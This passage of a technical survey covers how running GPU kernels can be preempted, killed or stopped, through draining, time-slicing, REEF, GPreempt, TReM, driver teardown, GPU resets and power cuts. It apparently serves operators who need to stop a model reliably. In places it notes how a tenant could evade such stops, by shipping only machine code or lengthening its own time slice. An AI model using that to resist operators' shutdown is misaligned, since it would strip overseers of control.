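CUDA has a special launch function for kernels with barriers of this kind. *Tally* detects this function and doesn't split those kernels, and Hummingbird doesn't split them either. None of the workloads in Tally's tests used such barriers. CUDA also lets programmers group blocks that communicate with one another into clusters, and Tally keeps each cluster together when it splits a kernel.

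But a programmer can also build a barrier out of ordinary memory operations, with each block repeatedly reading a shared variable until all have arrived, as in the barrier that Sorensen and colleagues describe. If someone launches such a kernel in the usual way, a tool that relies on the launch function to detect barriers will miss this one, and might split the kernel and make it hang.

Sorensen and colleagues propose that programmers insert a call to a function, offer_kill, at points where a kernel can manage with fewer blocks. When a block makes this call, the scheduler may end the block or let it continue, and any later barrier counts only the blocks that remain. The kernel can ask for more blocks again by calling request_fork.

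For example, a kernel that explores a graph level by level could start with four blocks and give up two after the first level, leaving the other two to divide the next level's nodes. An ordinary yield, in which a block leaves and comes back later, would work badly because all the other blocks would wait for it at the next barrier.

Yield points place extra requirements on the program, even though the scheduler doesn't have to save a departing block's state. All of a block's threads must reach the call together, and the program must redistribute the work whenever the number of blocks changes. The programmer also has to place the calls often enough, because the delay depends on how long the kernel runs between them. Sorensen and colleagues found the delay acceptable for a range of graphics tasks, using a prototype without special hardware or driver support.

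This method was designed for sharing a GPU, and it can't remove a kernel completely. At any given time, only the highest-numbered block can exit, and the scheduler must never end block 0, since that would end the kernel early. An operator who wants to remove the whole kernel still has to wait for block 0 to finish.

### Blocks that never reach the check

A block in an endless loop never finishes, so neither draining nor a flag checked between blocks can remove it. A persistent kernel's blocks run for as long as the kernel does, and Hummingbird does not split such kernels. If one fused kernel runs an entire decode step and its blocks stay on the SMs throughout, draining takes as long as the step.

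Checking for a stop request inside the block can shorten the wait, as it can in a persistent kernel. *The GPU Needs an Operating System* (2026) argues that kernels for shared GPUs should work in pieces of tens of microseconds, keep their progress in memory and stop between pieces on request. It proposes that compilers generate these kernels, with a time limit for each, because nobody will write thousands of them by hand. Today's kernels are mostly written as if they had every SM to themselves and would run to completion.

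Any such check is part of the kernel's own code, so a tenant who doesn't want to be interrupted could avoid it by supplying only machine code, which leaves Tally and Hummingbird no PTX to rewrite. Even a cooperative kernel has to be able to read the flag quickly. Hu and colleagues found that when jobs needed more memory than the GPU had, the flag used by REEF, another scheduler, could be moved out of GPU memory, which slowed the response.

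A compiler could insert a check into every loop, even an infinite one. But a block that stopped mid-loop would have unfinished results in its registers and shared memory, and it could resume only if those results had been saved.

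## How long does it take to interrupt a kernel and save its state?

Full preemption saves a block's unfinished results, so it can interrupt the block anywhere, even in an endless loop. NVIDIA GPUs have supported this for compute kernels since the Pascal generation of 2016. Earlier generations could switch between processes only when thread blocks ended, so a single long block could keep every other process waiting.

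NVIDIA doesn't publish the exact procedure, but any full preemption has to go through roughly these steps:

1. The SMs stop issuing instructions, so every thread halts between two instructions. Memory operations already under way finish.
2. The GPU copies the threads' registers and the blocks' shared memory to GPU memory. It also saves some bookkeeping, such as which instruction each group of threads had reached and which threads were waiting at a barrier.
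3. The GPU switches to the other context's memory mappings. If that context has an interrupted kernel of its own, the GPU loads the kernel's saved state. Otherwise it starts new blocks.

The blocking delay covers the first two steps, because the old work has left the SMs by the end of the second. Loading the other context delays whatever runs next. The delay depends on the amount of state, but not on how long the kernel or its blocks would have run.

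### How much state there is to move

Dividing the amount of state by the memory bandwidth gives a minimum for the time to save it. Let S be the number of SMs, R the size of each SM's registers, M the size of its shared memory and B the bandwidth. For a kernel that uses all of this space,

minimum saving time = S × (R + M) / B.

NVIDIA's specifications for the H100 list 132 SMs, each with 256 KB of registers and up to 228 KB of shared memory, and a bandwidth of 3.35 TB per second. That makes about 65 MB of state, so

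minimum saving time = 65 MB / 3.35 TB/s ≈ 20 µs.

Loading another kernel's state can take as long as saving the first kernel's. Saving takes less time if the kernel uses fewer registers, and more time if memory runs below its rated speed, as it usually does.

Gilman and Walls made a similar estimate of 38 µs for the RTX 3090. They counted 20,992 KB of registers, 10,496 KB of shared memory and first-level cache, 6,144 KB of second-level cache and 64 KB of constant memory. Saving this total at 936 GB per second would take about 40 µs, not 38. The second-level cache holds copies of data in GPU memory and doesn't need to be saved with the kernel, so about 34 µs is a better estimate of the minimum. The H100 has twice as much state to save, but its memory is 3.6 times as fast, so its minimum is lower.

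Interrupting only one SM might not be much quicker. Gilman and Walls estimate that it would take 37 µs, assuming the SM has only 1/82 of the bandwidth to save its 1/82 of the state. It would take less time if the SM could also use bandwidth that the other SMs left free.

Gilman and Walls also timed real switches. Two processes each launched a kernel with one block per SM, and a thread in every block kept recording the GPU's clock. On average, 145 µs passed between the last reading from one kernel and the first from the other. They attribute half of this to saving one kernel and half to loading the other, which gives 73 µs for saving, or about twice the minimum.

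However, Gilman and Walls suspect that the GPU leaves registers and shared memory in place between turns because moving them would take too long. When two processes each launched a kernel that needed five-eighths of every SM's registers, the second process crashed with an out-of-memory error, although the two kernels would never have run at the same time. Shared memory gave a similar result.

That explanation may not hold for other GPUs, and even on the RTX 3090 the 145 µs gap was long enough to move all the state out and in. Khodabandehlou and colleagues later alternated large matrix multiplications from two processes on an A100. Both ran, although two such kernels would probably not have fitted on an SM together, since each usually takes up most of the SM's registers or shared memory. Neither experiment tracked the state directly.

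### How quickly the time-slicer interrupts a long kernel

In the tiny-kernel tests by Khodabandehlou and colleagues, the busy process ran matrix multiplications of 61 ms each on the A100, and the other process launched its tiny kernel every 20 to 60 ms. The tiny kernel took this long to finish under each of NVIDIA's four slice settings:

| Slice setting | Median | 99th percentile | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
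| Default | 0.27 ms | 1.62 ms | 2.26 ms |
| Short | 0.28 ms | 1.70 ms | 2.37 ms |
| Medium | 11.0 ms | 33.7 ms | 33.8 ms |
| Long | 22.9 ms | 42.6 ms | 42.8 ms |

The tiny kernel took 0.05 ms when nothing else was running, so a switch adds about 0.2 ms. Waiting for the multiplication to finish would have taken 30 ms on average.

By the formula above, an A100 needs at least 30 µs to save its registers and shared memory, and the tiny kernel had no saved state to load. So most of the 0.2 ms must be spent on something other than moving data at full speed. Halting the threads, waiting for memory operations and changing the memory mappings could all contribute, but Khodabandehlou and colleagues don't break the time down.

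At the default setting, the longest delay is about one 2 ms slice plus the time to switch, because the GPU lets a process that has just begun a slice finish it before switching. At the long setting, the median delay of 22.9 ms is only slightly shorter than waiting for the multiplication to finish.

Shorter kernels made the typical delay longer. When the busy process ran 1 ms multiplications and paused after each one, the tiny kernel took a median of 0.69 ms. The GPU switched only after the running multiplication ended and the busy process had nothing left to run.

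The upper end of these measurements is not very stable. In a second run of the test with 61 ms multiplications at the default setting, the 99th percentile was 2.25 ms, compared with 1.62 ms in the first. On an H100 it was 2.00 ms.

Interruptions reduced the busy process's throughput by 1.2%. With about 40 ms between tiny kernels, that is roughly 0.5 ms lost per interruption, including the switch back.

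### How Berth turns short interruptions into priority

The time-slicer interrupts quickly, but it doesn't prioritise urgent work. In the Berth experiments, a request to ResNet-50 took 5.3 ms but kept the GPU busy for only 68% of that time. A training job with queued work can use each gap between the request's kernels, and may keep the GPU for a full slice. In one test alongside BERT training, 64.9% of requests met a 15 ms target under ordinary time-slicing, compared with 97.3% when the service ran alone.

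Berth's launch gate tries to keep training kernels off the GPU while a request is in progress. Khodabandehlou and colleagues attach its library to the driver's launch path, so it also catches kernels from closed-source libraries such as cuBLAS. When a request launches its first kernel, the library in that process sets a shared flag, which it clears when the process waits for the GPU to finish. The library in the training process blocks every launch while the flag is set and for 0.5 ms afterwards. The extra 0.5 ms keeps the gate closed between closely spaced requests.

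Between requests, the gate predicts each kernel's running time from a 12-second profile of the job and holds back launches while more than 1 ms of work is waiting. As with Orion, a 60 ms kernel can still launch when the queue is below that limit.

To deal with long kernels, Berth also shortens the training process's time slice. The CUDA driver normally requests a slice of 2.048 ms for each context, and Berth's library changes the request to 0.5 ms. In the second run with 61 ms multiplications, this reduced the 99th percentile for the tiny kernel from 2.25 to 0.55 ms. On the H100, it fell from 2.00 to 0.33 ms.

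One experiment shows why the gate needs the short slice. The background job ran 62.8 ms matrix multiplications back to back. With the gate alone, ResNet-50 met its target for 66.4% of requests, because a multiplication already running kept alternating with the request. With the short slice alone, it met the target for 96.6%.

The short slice was enough for a single service, but not for several at once. In 12 tests with several services, the worst-served one met its target for an average of 53.4% of requests with the slice alone, compared with 92.9% with the complete system. With ten services, the figure for the slice alone was 0%. The slice limits the length of each turn, but a training job that always has work in its queue keeps getting more turns. The complete system also gives services with tighter targets priority over those with looser ones, but adding this rule to the slice without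 the gate raised the average only to 60.3%.

Making the slice shorter doesn't solve this. A 0.1 ms slice comes with about 0.2 ms of switching, so the GPU spends more time changing contexts than running the training job. When Khodabandehlou and colleagues combined such a slice with the gate in a test with five services, both the services and the training job did worse than with the default slice.

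They also derive a limit on how much later a request can finish than it would alone. If f is the most work the gate allows in the queue before admitting another kernel, k the longest background kernel, n the number of turns the background job takes during the request, s its slice and c the time for a switch, then

extra delay ≤ min(f + k, n × s) + n × c.

Suppose the background job runs 62.8 ms kernels and takes five turns during a 5.3 ms request. With Berth's slice, the extra delay is at most

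min(1 + 62.8, 5 × 0.5) + 5 × 0.2 = 3.5 ms,

so the request finishes within 8.8 ms. With the driver's usual slice, the limit on the extra delay is 11.2 ms, and the request might take 16.5 ms and miss a 15 ms target.

This limit depends on four assumptions. The profile must predict the kernels correctly, and only one thread in the training process can launch them, because each thread has its own allowance for queued work. The requesting process must wait for the GPU between requests so that Berth can tell the requests apart. Finally, no other urgent service can compete for the GPU. The slice and switch times are also measured values that NVIDIA does not guarantee.

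The first assumption can fail without much effect. Khodabandehlou and colleagues trained BERT on texts of varying length, so its kernels ran up to 2.9 times as long as the profile predicted. The share of requests that met their targets fell by at most 2.8 percentage points, because the short slice still interrupted the kernels.

Language-model services need a different rule, because they generate tokens almost without pause and a gate that stayed closed would leave the training job with almost nothing. Berth therefore allows training work at the start of a decode step if there is time to spare. Suppose each step has 25 ms, usually takes 12 ms, and Berth keeps 5 ms in reserve. The service then needs the GPU to itself from

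25 − 12 − 5 = 8 ms

after the step began. After allowing 1 ms for queued work and 0.3 ms for a switch, the gate closes at 6.7 ms. In tests with small Qwen models, at least 99.8% of requests met their targets, provided that no other kind of service shared the GPU. Training jobs ran at 17% to 38% of their normal speed.

Berth was tested most widely on image and language models that served requests at different rates. Across 31 such tests, services met their targets for 95.8% of requests on average, compared with 97.9% when they ran alone and 48.9% under ordinary time-slicing. The background jobs kept 48% of their normal throughput, about as much as under time-slicing. But the 99th-percentile latency of the worst-served service was 1.2 times its target in the median test and 5 times its target in one test.

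Under Berth, a 60 ms background kernel that is running when a request arrives keeps getting time slices until it finishes, and a persistent kernel would keep getting them indefinitely. Berth also relies on the operator starting every process and on tenants not trying to get around it. The call that sets the slice length requires no special privileges, so a tenant running its own code could give itself a longer slice.

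### Why some papers say NVIDIA GPUs can't preempt

In the Berth measurements, an ordinary A100 interrupted 61 ms kernels within a fraction of a millisecond. Hu and colleagues, however, write that NVIDIA's GPUs don't support "proactive preemption" and that users can't preempt a kernel after submitting it. *Microsecond-scale Preemption for Concurrent GPU-accelerated DNN Inferences* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) also says that ordinary GPUs lack efficient preemptive scheduling.

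The disagreement is mostly about what counts as preemption. The time-slicer interrupts kernels automatically, but CUDA has no function that interrupts a particular kernel on demand and keeps it off the SMs until the program lets it resume. Hu and colleagues mention an undocumented driver call that can interrupt a kernel, but it works only on certain GPU generations and the kernel can't resume afterwards.

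A user can still interrupt a kernel by launching work from another process, as in the tiny-kernel tests, but can't choose exactly when the switch happens.

The time-slicer also doesn't help when urgent and background work share a time slice, as happens with streams in one process or with MPS clients. The urgent work then has to wait for running blocks to finish.

NVIDIA's GPUs can interrupt a running background kernel when its time slice runs out if the urgent job is in a separate context and the jobs aren't using MPS. Within one context, urgent work has to wait for the kernel to finish, but Hu and colleagues go too far when they conclude that this is always the case.

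The time-slicer also has to clear the whole GPU. Gilman and Walls propose hardware that could interrupt only some of a kernel's blocks, so that a small urgent kernel could start on a few SMs without stopping all the background work.

### Controlling the time-slicer through the driver

GPreempt, by Fan and colleagues, uses time slices to make the background job yield the GPU almost on demand. Khodabandehlou and colleagues report that GPreempt's released code gives the urgent context a 1-second slice and the background context a 1 µs slice. The background kernel's slice has nearly always run out, so the GPU can switch as soon as urgent work arrives. The urgent context can then keep the GPU for up to a second if it has work to run. Setting the slices this way requires a modified driver.

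GPreempt also starts the switch early when it can. When a request is expected, the program launches a small blocking kernel in the urgent context, 100 µs ahead in the released code. The GPU then interrupts the background job while the program is still preparing the request's data. The blocking kernel occupies the GPU until the request's kernels are ready.

Gilman and Walls had suggested hiding the interruption time in a similar way between the kernels of a single model. In ResNet-152, they found a 137 µs kernel with only 32 blocks followed by a 2 µs kernel with 512 blocks. If the GPU could interrupt individual blocks, it could clear space for the second kernel while the first was running. Otherwise, the interruption could take many times longer than the 2 µs kernel.

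Fan and colleagues report preemption within 40 µs and latency for urgent work comparable to running it alone. The method also works for kernels that aren't idempotent, because the GPU saves their state instead of restarting them.

Khodabandehlou and colleagues repeated one of GPreempt's tests, in which VGG-19 received 100 requests a second while ResNet-152 ran continuously in the background. GPreempt delayed each request by 153 µs, compared with 631 µs for ordinary time-slicing, and the background job lost 19% of its throughput. They also tested GPreempt without the early start, using ResNet-50 requests and a background job of matrix multiplications. In that test, 71.6% of requests met their target, compared with 93.8% when ResNet-50 ran alone.

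The 40 µs figure is therefore a poor guide to how quickly an operator could stop a kernel without warning. Starting the switch early shortens the wait, but it requires advance notice of the request. Without that notice, the operator would have to wait for the whole switch, which took about 0.2 ms on the A100 in the Berth tests.

GPreempt's released code is limited to two contexts in one process and doesn't support PyTorch or training. Khodabandehlou and colleagues attribute these limits to the code rather than the idea.

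*gpu_ext* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) adds about 100 lines to NVIDIA's open driver modules so that an administrator can change the driver's scheduling by loading small policy programs, without building each policy into the driver. The programs are loaded through eBPF, a Linux facility that checks them for safety before running them inside the operating system. When a process creates a queue on the GPU, a policy can set the priority and slice length of the queue's time-slice group, choose how often the group gets a turn, or refuse the queue. A policy can also call a function that triggers a context switch through the driver.

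This function is closer to an interrupt command than anything in ordinary CUDA, but a context switch alone doesn't prevent the old context from running again. Denying a new process a queue can keep it from starting work, but doesn't stop launches into existing queues.

Zheng and colleagues tested the scheduling on an RTX 5090 with two urgent processes, which had 1-second time slices, and four background processes, which had 200 µs slices. Compared with NVIDIA's normal scheduling, it reduced the urgent processes' 99th-percentile launch latency by 95% without changing background throughput. This percentage can't be compared with GPreempt's 40 µs without knowing the remaining latency.

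Long slices can also make a process harder to stop. An operator who waits for the slice of one of the urgent processes to run out could wait as long as a second. To interrupt it sooner, the operator would have to shorten the slice or trigger a switch directly.

Zheng and colleagues found that changing the slices gave an improvement of less than 1% when the processes needed more memory than the GPU had, because the processes spent their time waiting for data from the host's memory. Policies that controlled which data stayed on the GPU reduced total completion time by 55% to 92%. Taking the SMs away from a background job may therefore do little for an urgent job if the data the urgent job needs is no longer on the GPU.

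Other systems control the switching differently. *Work-in-Progress* (Weaver and Bakita, 2025) describes a scheduler that keeps processes in a priority queue and requires no changes to applications. When an image model shared the GPU with other work, the scheduler lowered the model's maximum latency by 32% to 41% compared with NVIDIA's default. Khodabandehlou and colleagues also describe GCAPS, which gives contexts priorities on embedded GPUs, and XSched, which can interrupt a context by setting its time slice to zero. Valve disables the background job's channels while a request is active.

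## Can a running kernel be killed outright?

A GPU driver can kill a running kernel, even one in an endless loop, and does so when it cleans up after a process that has ended. Han and colleagues point out that this cleanup also frees the process's GPU memory, and that reloading a model's weights can take a few seconds. CUDA has no documented function that kills a running kernel but keeps the weights in memory, so researchers have had to find other ways to do this.

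Killing a kernel can be faster than full preemption because there is no state to save. However, the running blocks lose their unfinished work. Nothing records how far the kernel had got, so it has to restart from the beginning if someone still needs its result.

### How REEF clears an AMD GPU

REEF, a system by Han and colleagues, kills background inference kernels when an urgent request arrives and runs them again later. It runs on AMD's Radeon Instinct MI50, which has 60 compute units (AMD's counterpart to SMs). AMD's software is open source, so the researchers could change both the driver and the library that launches kernels.

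A launched kernel can be in a host queue (a list that the launching library keeps for each stream), in a device queue that the GPU reads directly, or on the compute units. REEF clears all three:

1. It empties the host queue by erasing the pointer to the start of the list. A background thread frees the memory afterwards. This takes 3 µs, compared with 17 µs if REEF frees the memory straight away.
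2. The host can't safely delete entries from the device queue, because the GPU may be reading them. REEF's compiler therefore adds a check to the start of every kernel. The host sets a flag in GPU memory, and each queued kernel starts, reads the flag and exits. This takes 31 µs.
3. REEF kills the running kernels with a modified version of the driver function that cleans up after dead processes. The modified function leaves GPU memory alone and takes less than 3 µs.

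The whole procedure took 35 to 38 µs for each of five image and language models. Discarding the queued kernels with the same flag but letting the running ones finish took 268 to 790 µs. When Han and colleagues simulated models with up to 500 queued kernels, or kernels of up to 500 µs, REEF's delay stayed below 40 µs, while the delay from waiting grew in proportion.

Most of REEF's delay comes from emptying the device queue. Killing the kernels takes under 3 µs, whereas saving the roughly 15 MB of registers in the MI50's compute units would take at least 15 µs at the card's rated bandwidth of 1 TB per second. But emptying the device queue originally took 424 µs, which Han and colleagues reduced by limiting the queue to four kernels. A queue of one would empty faster, but the GPU would often have to wait for the host, and a ResNet inference took 14.3 ms with a queue of one instead of 12.3 ms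 with four. Han and colleagues suggest that a GPU command to discard queued kernels could reduce the total delay to 10 µs.

REEF can't identify exactly which kernel it has killed, so it restarts the model four kernels before the last one it sent to the device queue. If the last one was kernel 100, it restarts at kernel 96, and at most five kernels run twice. Restarting took between 70 and 245 µs, or about 2% of the inference time for most models and 5.1% for VGG, which has fewer and longer kernels.

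In a test with request times recorded from Apollo, a self-driving system, five background clients kept the GPU busy between urgent requests. The urgent requests took less than 2% longer than on a dedicated GPU, and the GPU completed 7.7 times as many requests in total.

These results depend on REEF controlling everything that runs on the GPU. Its kill function ends all running kernels, so it can't kill only one tenant's kernel. The flag works only for kernels that REEF's compiler has modified to check it. Any other queued kernel would still start when the GPU reached it, and REEF would have to kill it separately.

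NVIDIA's closed software prevents most of this, so Han and colleagues made a restricted version, REEF-N, which holds kernels in its own queues and limits how many it passes to CUDA. It uses the flag to discard kernels already in CUDA's queues, but has to wait for running ones to finish. On a V100, its delay was between 71 and 288 µs, depending on the workload. On the AMD GPU, REEF-N's delay was on average about twice that of full REEF. The difference was this small because the kernels were short, and killing running kernels would save far more time with long ones.

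### When a killed kernel can safely run again

REEF relies on idempotent kernels, which can be aborted and run again from the start with the same result. A kernel that adds arrays a and b and writes the sum to a third array c is idempotent. If it stops halfway, half of c is correct, and the second run writes the same values there again. A kernel that writes the sum back into a is not idempotent:

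a ← a + b.

Suppose this kernel has 10,000 blocks and someone kills it after 6,000 have finished. Running it again adds b a second time to the entries those 6,000 blocks handled, so those entries end up as a + 2b while the rest are correct. Nothing crashes, so the error may go unnoticed. Training has the same problem when a kernel updates the model's weights in place, because rerunning it would apply the same update twice to part of the model.

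Han and colleagues found that all 320 kernels from 11 models in the test suite of TVM, a compiler for AI models, were idempotent. This is plausible for inference, which mostly consists of matrix arithmetic that reads inputs and fixed weights and writes its output elsewhere, but it is weak evidence that training kernels are idempotent too.

A simple way to check a kernel is to look for any memory location that it reads and later overwrites. If there are none, and the kernel uses nothing else that changes between runs, such as a clock or a shared counter, it is safe to restart. The check is stricter than necessary. ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, can safely overwrite its own input, since

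max(0, max(0, x)) = max(0, x).

But reading the kernel's code may not be enough. The code for c = a + b becomes unsafe if the program that launches it passes the same address for a and c, so a reliable check also has to cover the addresses used in each launch.

Restarting from an earlier kernel, as REEF does, may be unsafe even if every kernel in the series is idempotent. Suppose kernel 96 reads buffer A and writes buffer B, and kernel 97 reads B and writes its result to A to save memory. Each can be repeated safely on its own. But if REEF goes back to kernel 96 after kernel 97 has run, kernel 96 reads the wrong input. Going back is safe only if no kernel since the restart point has overwritten data that the restarted kernels need.

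Han and colleagues mention a published method for making non-idempotent kernels restartable by turning each one into a transaction that takes effect completely or not at all. For example, the kernel could write its results to a separate copy of the data and replace the original only at the end. They left this for future work because they hadn't found an inference kernel that needed it. An operator who wants to stop a model permanently doesn't need idempotence, since nobody will use the half-finished results.

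### TReM: a kill from inside the GPU

*TReM* (Pavlidakis, Mavridis and colleagues) describes a way to kill kernels on NVIDIA GPUs without changing the driver. Each kernel is launched by a single-threaded wrapper kernel, using a CUDA feature that lets one kernel launch another. The wrapper then repeatedly reads a flag in memory. When the host sets the flag, the wrapper executes a trap, the instruction that normally runs when a kernel fails one of its own checks. The trap aborts all the kernels in the same context, including the one the wrapper launched.

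The trap makes the context unusable, so the process can't launch anything else. TReM keeps spare processes with CUDA already running and starts the next task in one of them.

Pavlidakis and colleagues compared this with killing the process and with an exit instruction, which each thread has to execute for itself. They used a Quadro P1000, a small workstation GPU, ran each test 20 times, and measured how long it took until the next kernel could start:

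| Threads in the kernel | Killing the process | Exit instruction | TReM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 3,000 ms | 130 ms | 22 ms |
| 1,024 | 3,000 ms | 195 ms | 22 ms |
| 4,096 | 3,000 ms | 600 ms | 22 ms |
| 16,384 | 3,000 ms | 1,430 ms | 22 ms |

Stopping the kernel takes 5 of TReM's 22 ms, and the first CUDA call in the new process takes the other 17. Moving the flag between host and GPU memory takes about 1.2 ms of the 5 ms, and the call the host uses to detect that the kernel has stopped takes the rest. The kernel may therefore stop running on the SMs well before the 5 ms have passed.

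TReM's delay stayed the same as the kernel grew, which is a useful property. Pavlidakis and colleagues describe the latency as bounded because of this, and criticise earlier systems for lacking a bound, but 20 trials don't establish a worst case. And most of the delay comes from the CUDA software, which NVIDIA can change at any time.

The old context still takes up GPU memory after the trap. Clearing it takes another 60 ms, and TReM delays this step unless the next task needs the memory. The wrapper also occupies 32 of the P1000's 640 cores while a task runs, though this would be less than 1% of a V100's cores.

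Unlike REEF, TReM discards the whole task and restarts it from data held on the host. This repeats more work, but it is safe even if a kernel overwrites its inputs in GPU memory, because the new run gets a fresh copy.

Pavlidakis and colleagues tested TReM on four GPUs with short tasks of 1 to 170 ms and batch tasks that ran for up to five minutes. At full load, 98% to 99% of the short tasks finished within 200 ms, compared with 90% to 93% when they had to wait for batch tasks to end. The discarded work came to at most 3% of computing time, partly because TReM kills the batch task that started most recently. A task that has run for hours would lose much more, so Pavlidakis and colleagues recommend saving checkpoints (copies of the task's progress), which limit the loss to the work done since the last checkpoint. A task could also be killed each time it starts, so they suggest moving it to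 another server after a certain number of kills.

TReM doesn't work under MPS, because NVIDIA doesn't allow MPS clients to launch one kernel from another.

### Killing a process on a Linux server

Operators usually stop a job by killing its process. On Linux, a program can ignore SIGTERM, the ordinary request to exit, but not SIGKILL. After SIGKILL, Linux ends the process's threads and closes its connection to the GPU driver. The driver then removes the process's channels, ends any kernels still on the SMs and frees the GPU memory the process was using.

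NVIDIA's driver records GPU errors and similar events in the system log under numbered Xid codes. According to NVIDIA's *Xid Errors*, the driver logs Xid 45, "preemptive channel removal", when it tears down a program's GPU work after Ctrl-C, SIGKILL or a GPU reset. Xid 45 can also mark channels affected by some other failure, according to NVIDIA's *GPU Node Triage*, so the entry doesn't prove that an operator stopped the job.

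NVIDIA gives no maximum time for this teardown. Pavlidakis and colleagues measured the 3 seconds on an old GPU with CUDA 9, so the figure may not apply to newer systems.

The teardown may not begin if a thread in the Linux process is in an uninterruptible wait, which means that it is waiting inside the operating system, often for a reply from a device, and can't respond to signals until the wait ends. SIGKILL then stays pending, the process's connection to the driver stays open, and kernels already in the GPU's queue can keep running. If the reply never comes, the process may remain until someone reboots the server.

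The driver also depends on the GPU to carry out its commands. On recent GPUs, much of the driver's work runs on the GPU System Processor (GSP), a small processor on the GPU. If the GSP doesn't respond in time, the driver logs Xid 119. Crusoe's *XID Errors Observed in Dmesg*, a support page from a cloud provider, shows a log in which the driver stopped waiting for a GSP after 6 seconds. The program waiting for the reply was nvidia-smi, the tool operators use to inspect and reset GPUs. NVIDIA says that if the error persists, operators may need to reset the GPU or power cycle the server.

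Xid 109, a "context switch timeout", is the error most directly related to preemption. NVIDIA doesn't say how long the timeout is, and the possible causes it lists include bugs in the user's program, overheating and faulty hardware. In *Multiple CUDA/RTX/Vulkan application crashing with Xid (13,109) errors*, a thread on NVIDIA's forum, a user describes a PyTorch program that crashed with this error after anywhere from 10 minutes to 10 hours. The timeout can end a job that nobody wanted to stop, and an operator can't rely on it to end a job within a known time.

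### What a kill does to other MPS clients

NVIDIA's terminate command is the safe way to end an MPS client's GPU work. It returns once the server has destroyed the client's contexts, but NVIDIA doesn't say how long that may take. According to NVIDIA's *Troubleshooting Guide*, the server restricts new connections in the meantime, while clients already connected continue normally.

A user can also give the command the wrong process number. A program inside a container may be process 6 there and process 1024 on the host, and NVIDIA warns that the command needs the number visible to the program that controls MPS.

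A fatal fault in one client can also spread to clients on other GPUs. In NVIDIA's example, client A uses GPU 0, B uses GPUs 0 and 1, C uses GPU 1, and D uses GPU 2. A fatal fault in A also ends the work of B, which shares GPU 0 with A, and of C, which shares GPU 1 with B, but D continues.

The server then refuses new clients on GPUs 0 and 1 until A, B and C have all exited, and NVIDIA leaves it to these clients to exit on their own. A client in an uninterruptible wait cannot exit, so neither GPU can return to service under that server while the wait lasts.

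### Windows' two-second timeout

Microsoft's *WDDM support for timeout detection and recovery* gives the time limit Windows uses to detect a frozen GPU. When a piece of work takes too long, Windows tries to preempt it. If the GPU neither finishes the work nor gives it up within two seconds, Windows treats the GPU as frozen and calls the GPU maker's driver to reset it. Windows then clears everything from the GPU's memory and restores the desktop.

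Resetting the whole GPU can affect every program that uses it. Epic Games' *Dealing with a GPU crash when using Unreal Engine* says that all running applications receive a "device removed" error and have to set up their GPU work again. Microsoft's *TDR in Windows 8 and later* describes a milder method, in which the driver resets only part of the GPU. With this method, Windows can also block the process causing the timeouts from using the GPU.

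Stopping a kernel this way can take longer than two seconds, because the reset starts only after the timeout. The timeout also applies only when preemption fails. A kernel in an endless loop might yield the GPU every time Windows tries to preempt it, and could then keep resuming for as long as its process exists. The mechanism is meant to keep the computer responsive, so an operator still has to kill the process to stop a particular job.

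If the driver itself gets stuck, so that threads don't leave it within a set time during recovery, Windows deliberately crashes the computer, according to Microsoft's *Testing and debugging TDR during driver development*. By default, it also crashes the computer at the sixth GPU hang within a minute. SIGKILL on Linux has no comparable deadline. Administrators can change the Windows limits, so the two-second figure is only the default.

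### Resetting the GPU, rebooting and cutting the power

If killing the process doesn't work, an operator can take stronger measures, each of which stops more of the other work on the server:

| Measure | What it ends | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Kill the process | The process and its GPU work | Linux, the driver and a responsive GPU |
| Reset the GPU | All work on the GPU, and sometimes on GPUs linked to it | The driver, administrator rights and no program using the GPU |
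| Restart the virtual machine | Everything in that machine | The host software that runs virtual machines |
| Reboot the server | Everything on the server | An operating system that can still shut down, or a separate way to force a restart |
| Cut the power | Everything on the server | A working power switch and access to it |

NVIDIA's *Analyzing Xid Errors with the Xid Catalog* helps operators decide whether to restart the application, reset the GPU or contact support. For some errors, the driver also logs Xid 154 with a recommended recovery action. These instructions are for repairing a faulty GPU, but an operator trying to remove a stuck job has much the same options.

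A GPU can be reset only when no program is using it, not even a monitoring tool or a second copy of nvidia-smi. This can create a deadlock when a process is in an uninterruptible wait for a GPU that doesn't respond, because the process's open connection can prevent the reset that might make the GPU respond again. The operator then has to reboot the machine.

On servers with NVSwitch, the chips that connect GPUs, a reset may also affect healthy GPUs. NVIDIA says that on Ampere GPUs (such as the A100), an operator can reset a single GPU only while Fabric Manager, the program that manages the connections, is running. Otherwise the operator has to reset all the connected GPUs and switches together. Hopper (such as the H100) and later GPUs don't have this restriction. A cloud customer may not be able to reset a GPU. On Ampere, a reset doesn't work from inside a virtual machine, and on later GPUs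 it depends on what the cloud provider allows.

Recovering from Xid 95, a memory error that affects several applications, can disrupt other tenants' work. If MIG has divided the GPU into instances, NVIDIA tells operators to stop sending work to the other instances, wait for their current work to finish and then reset the GPU. This could take hours if one of them is training a model, and an operator who couldn't wait would have to kill the other tenants' jobs. Without MIG, NVIDIA recommends rebooting the server immediately. Crusoe tells customers with the same error to try resetting the GPU, then resetting the virtual machine, then stopping and starting it, and finally to contact support.

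Sometimes the driver can't reach the GPU, often because a hardware connection has failed. NVIDIA's driver logs this as Xid 79, "GPU has fallen off the bus". A server log in the forum thread *Xid 79 Error* shows this happening to an RTX 4090 at 1:21 a.m., with the server still running at 8:38. During those seven hours, the driver couldn't tell the GPU to stop anything. A GPU that has lost its connection may still be running, but it can no longer receive new kernels from the host or return results to it.

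A reboot may fix this, but it doesn't always cut the GPU's power. For Xid 110, a rare security fault, NVIDIA recommends a cold reset, which means switching the whole system off and on again.

Cutting the server's power stops a running kernel whatever state the kernel, the driver or the GSP is in, and it erases the GPU's memory. It also ends every other job on the server, and a training job loses all progress since its last checkpoint. If the job spans several servers, the processes on the others may wait for results that never arrive. Cluster management software may treat the power cut as a hardware failure and restart the job elsewhere from its checkpoint, so an operator who wants the model to stay off also has to cancel the job.

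## How do the delays compare on the same workload?

Researchers have mostly measured each method of stopping a kernel on a different GPU with different programs, so their results don't show which is fastest. Two studies from the mid-2010s compared several methods on the same programs, but both simulated the hardware because NVIDIA's GPUs couldn't yet interrupt a compute kernel partway.

### Draining compared with saving the state

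In 2014, Tanasic and colleagues compared draining with full preemption. They recorded programs running on a K20c, an NVIDIA GPU with 13 SMs and 208 GB per second of memory bandwidth, and replayed the recordings in a simulator that added one mechanism or the other. In full preemption, the simulated SM finished the instructions already under way, then ran a routine in which the threads saved their registers and shared memory. Both mechanisms could clear a single SM while the others kept working.

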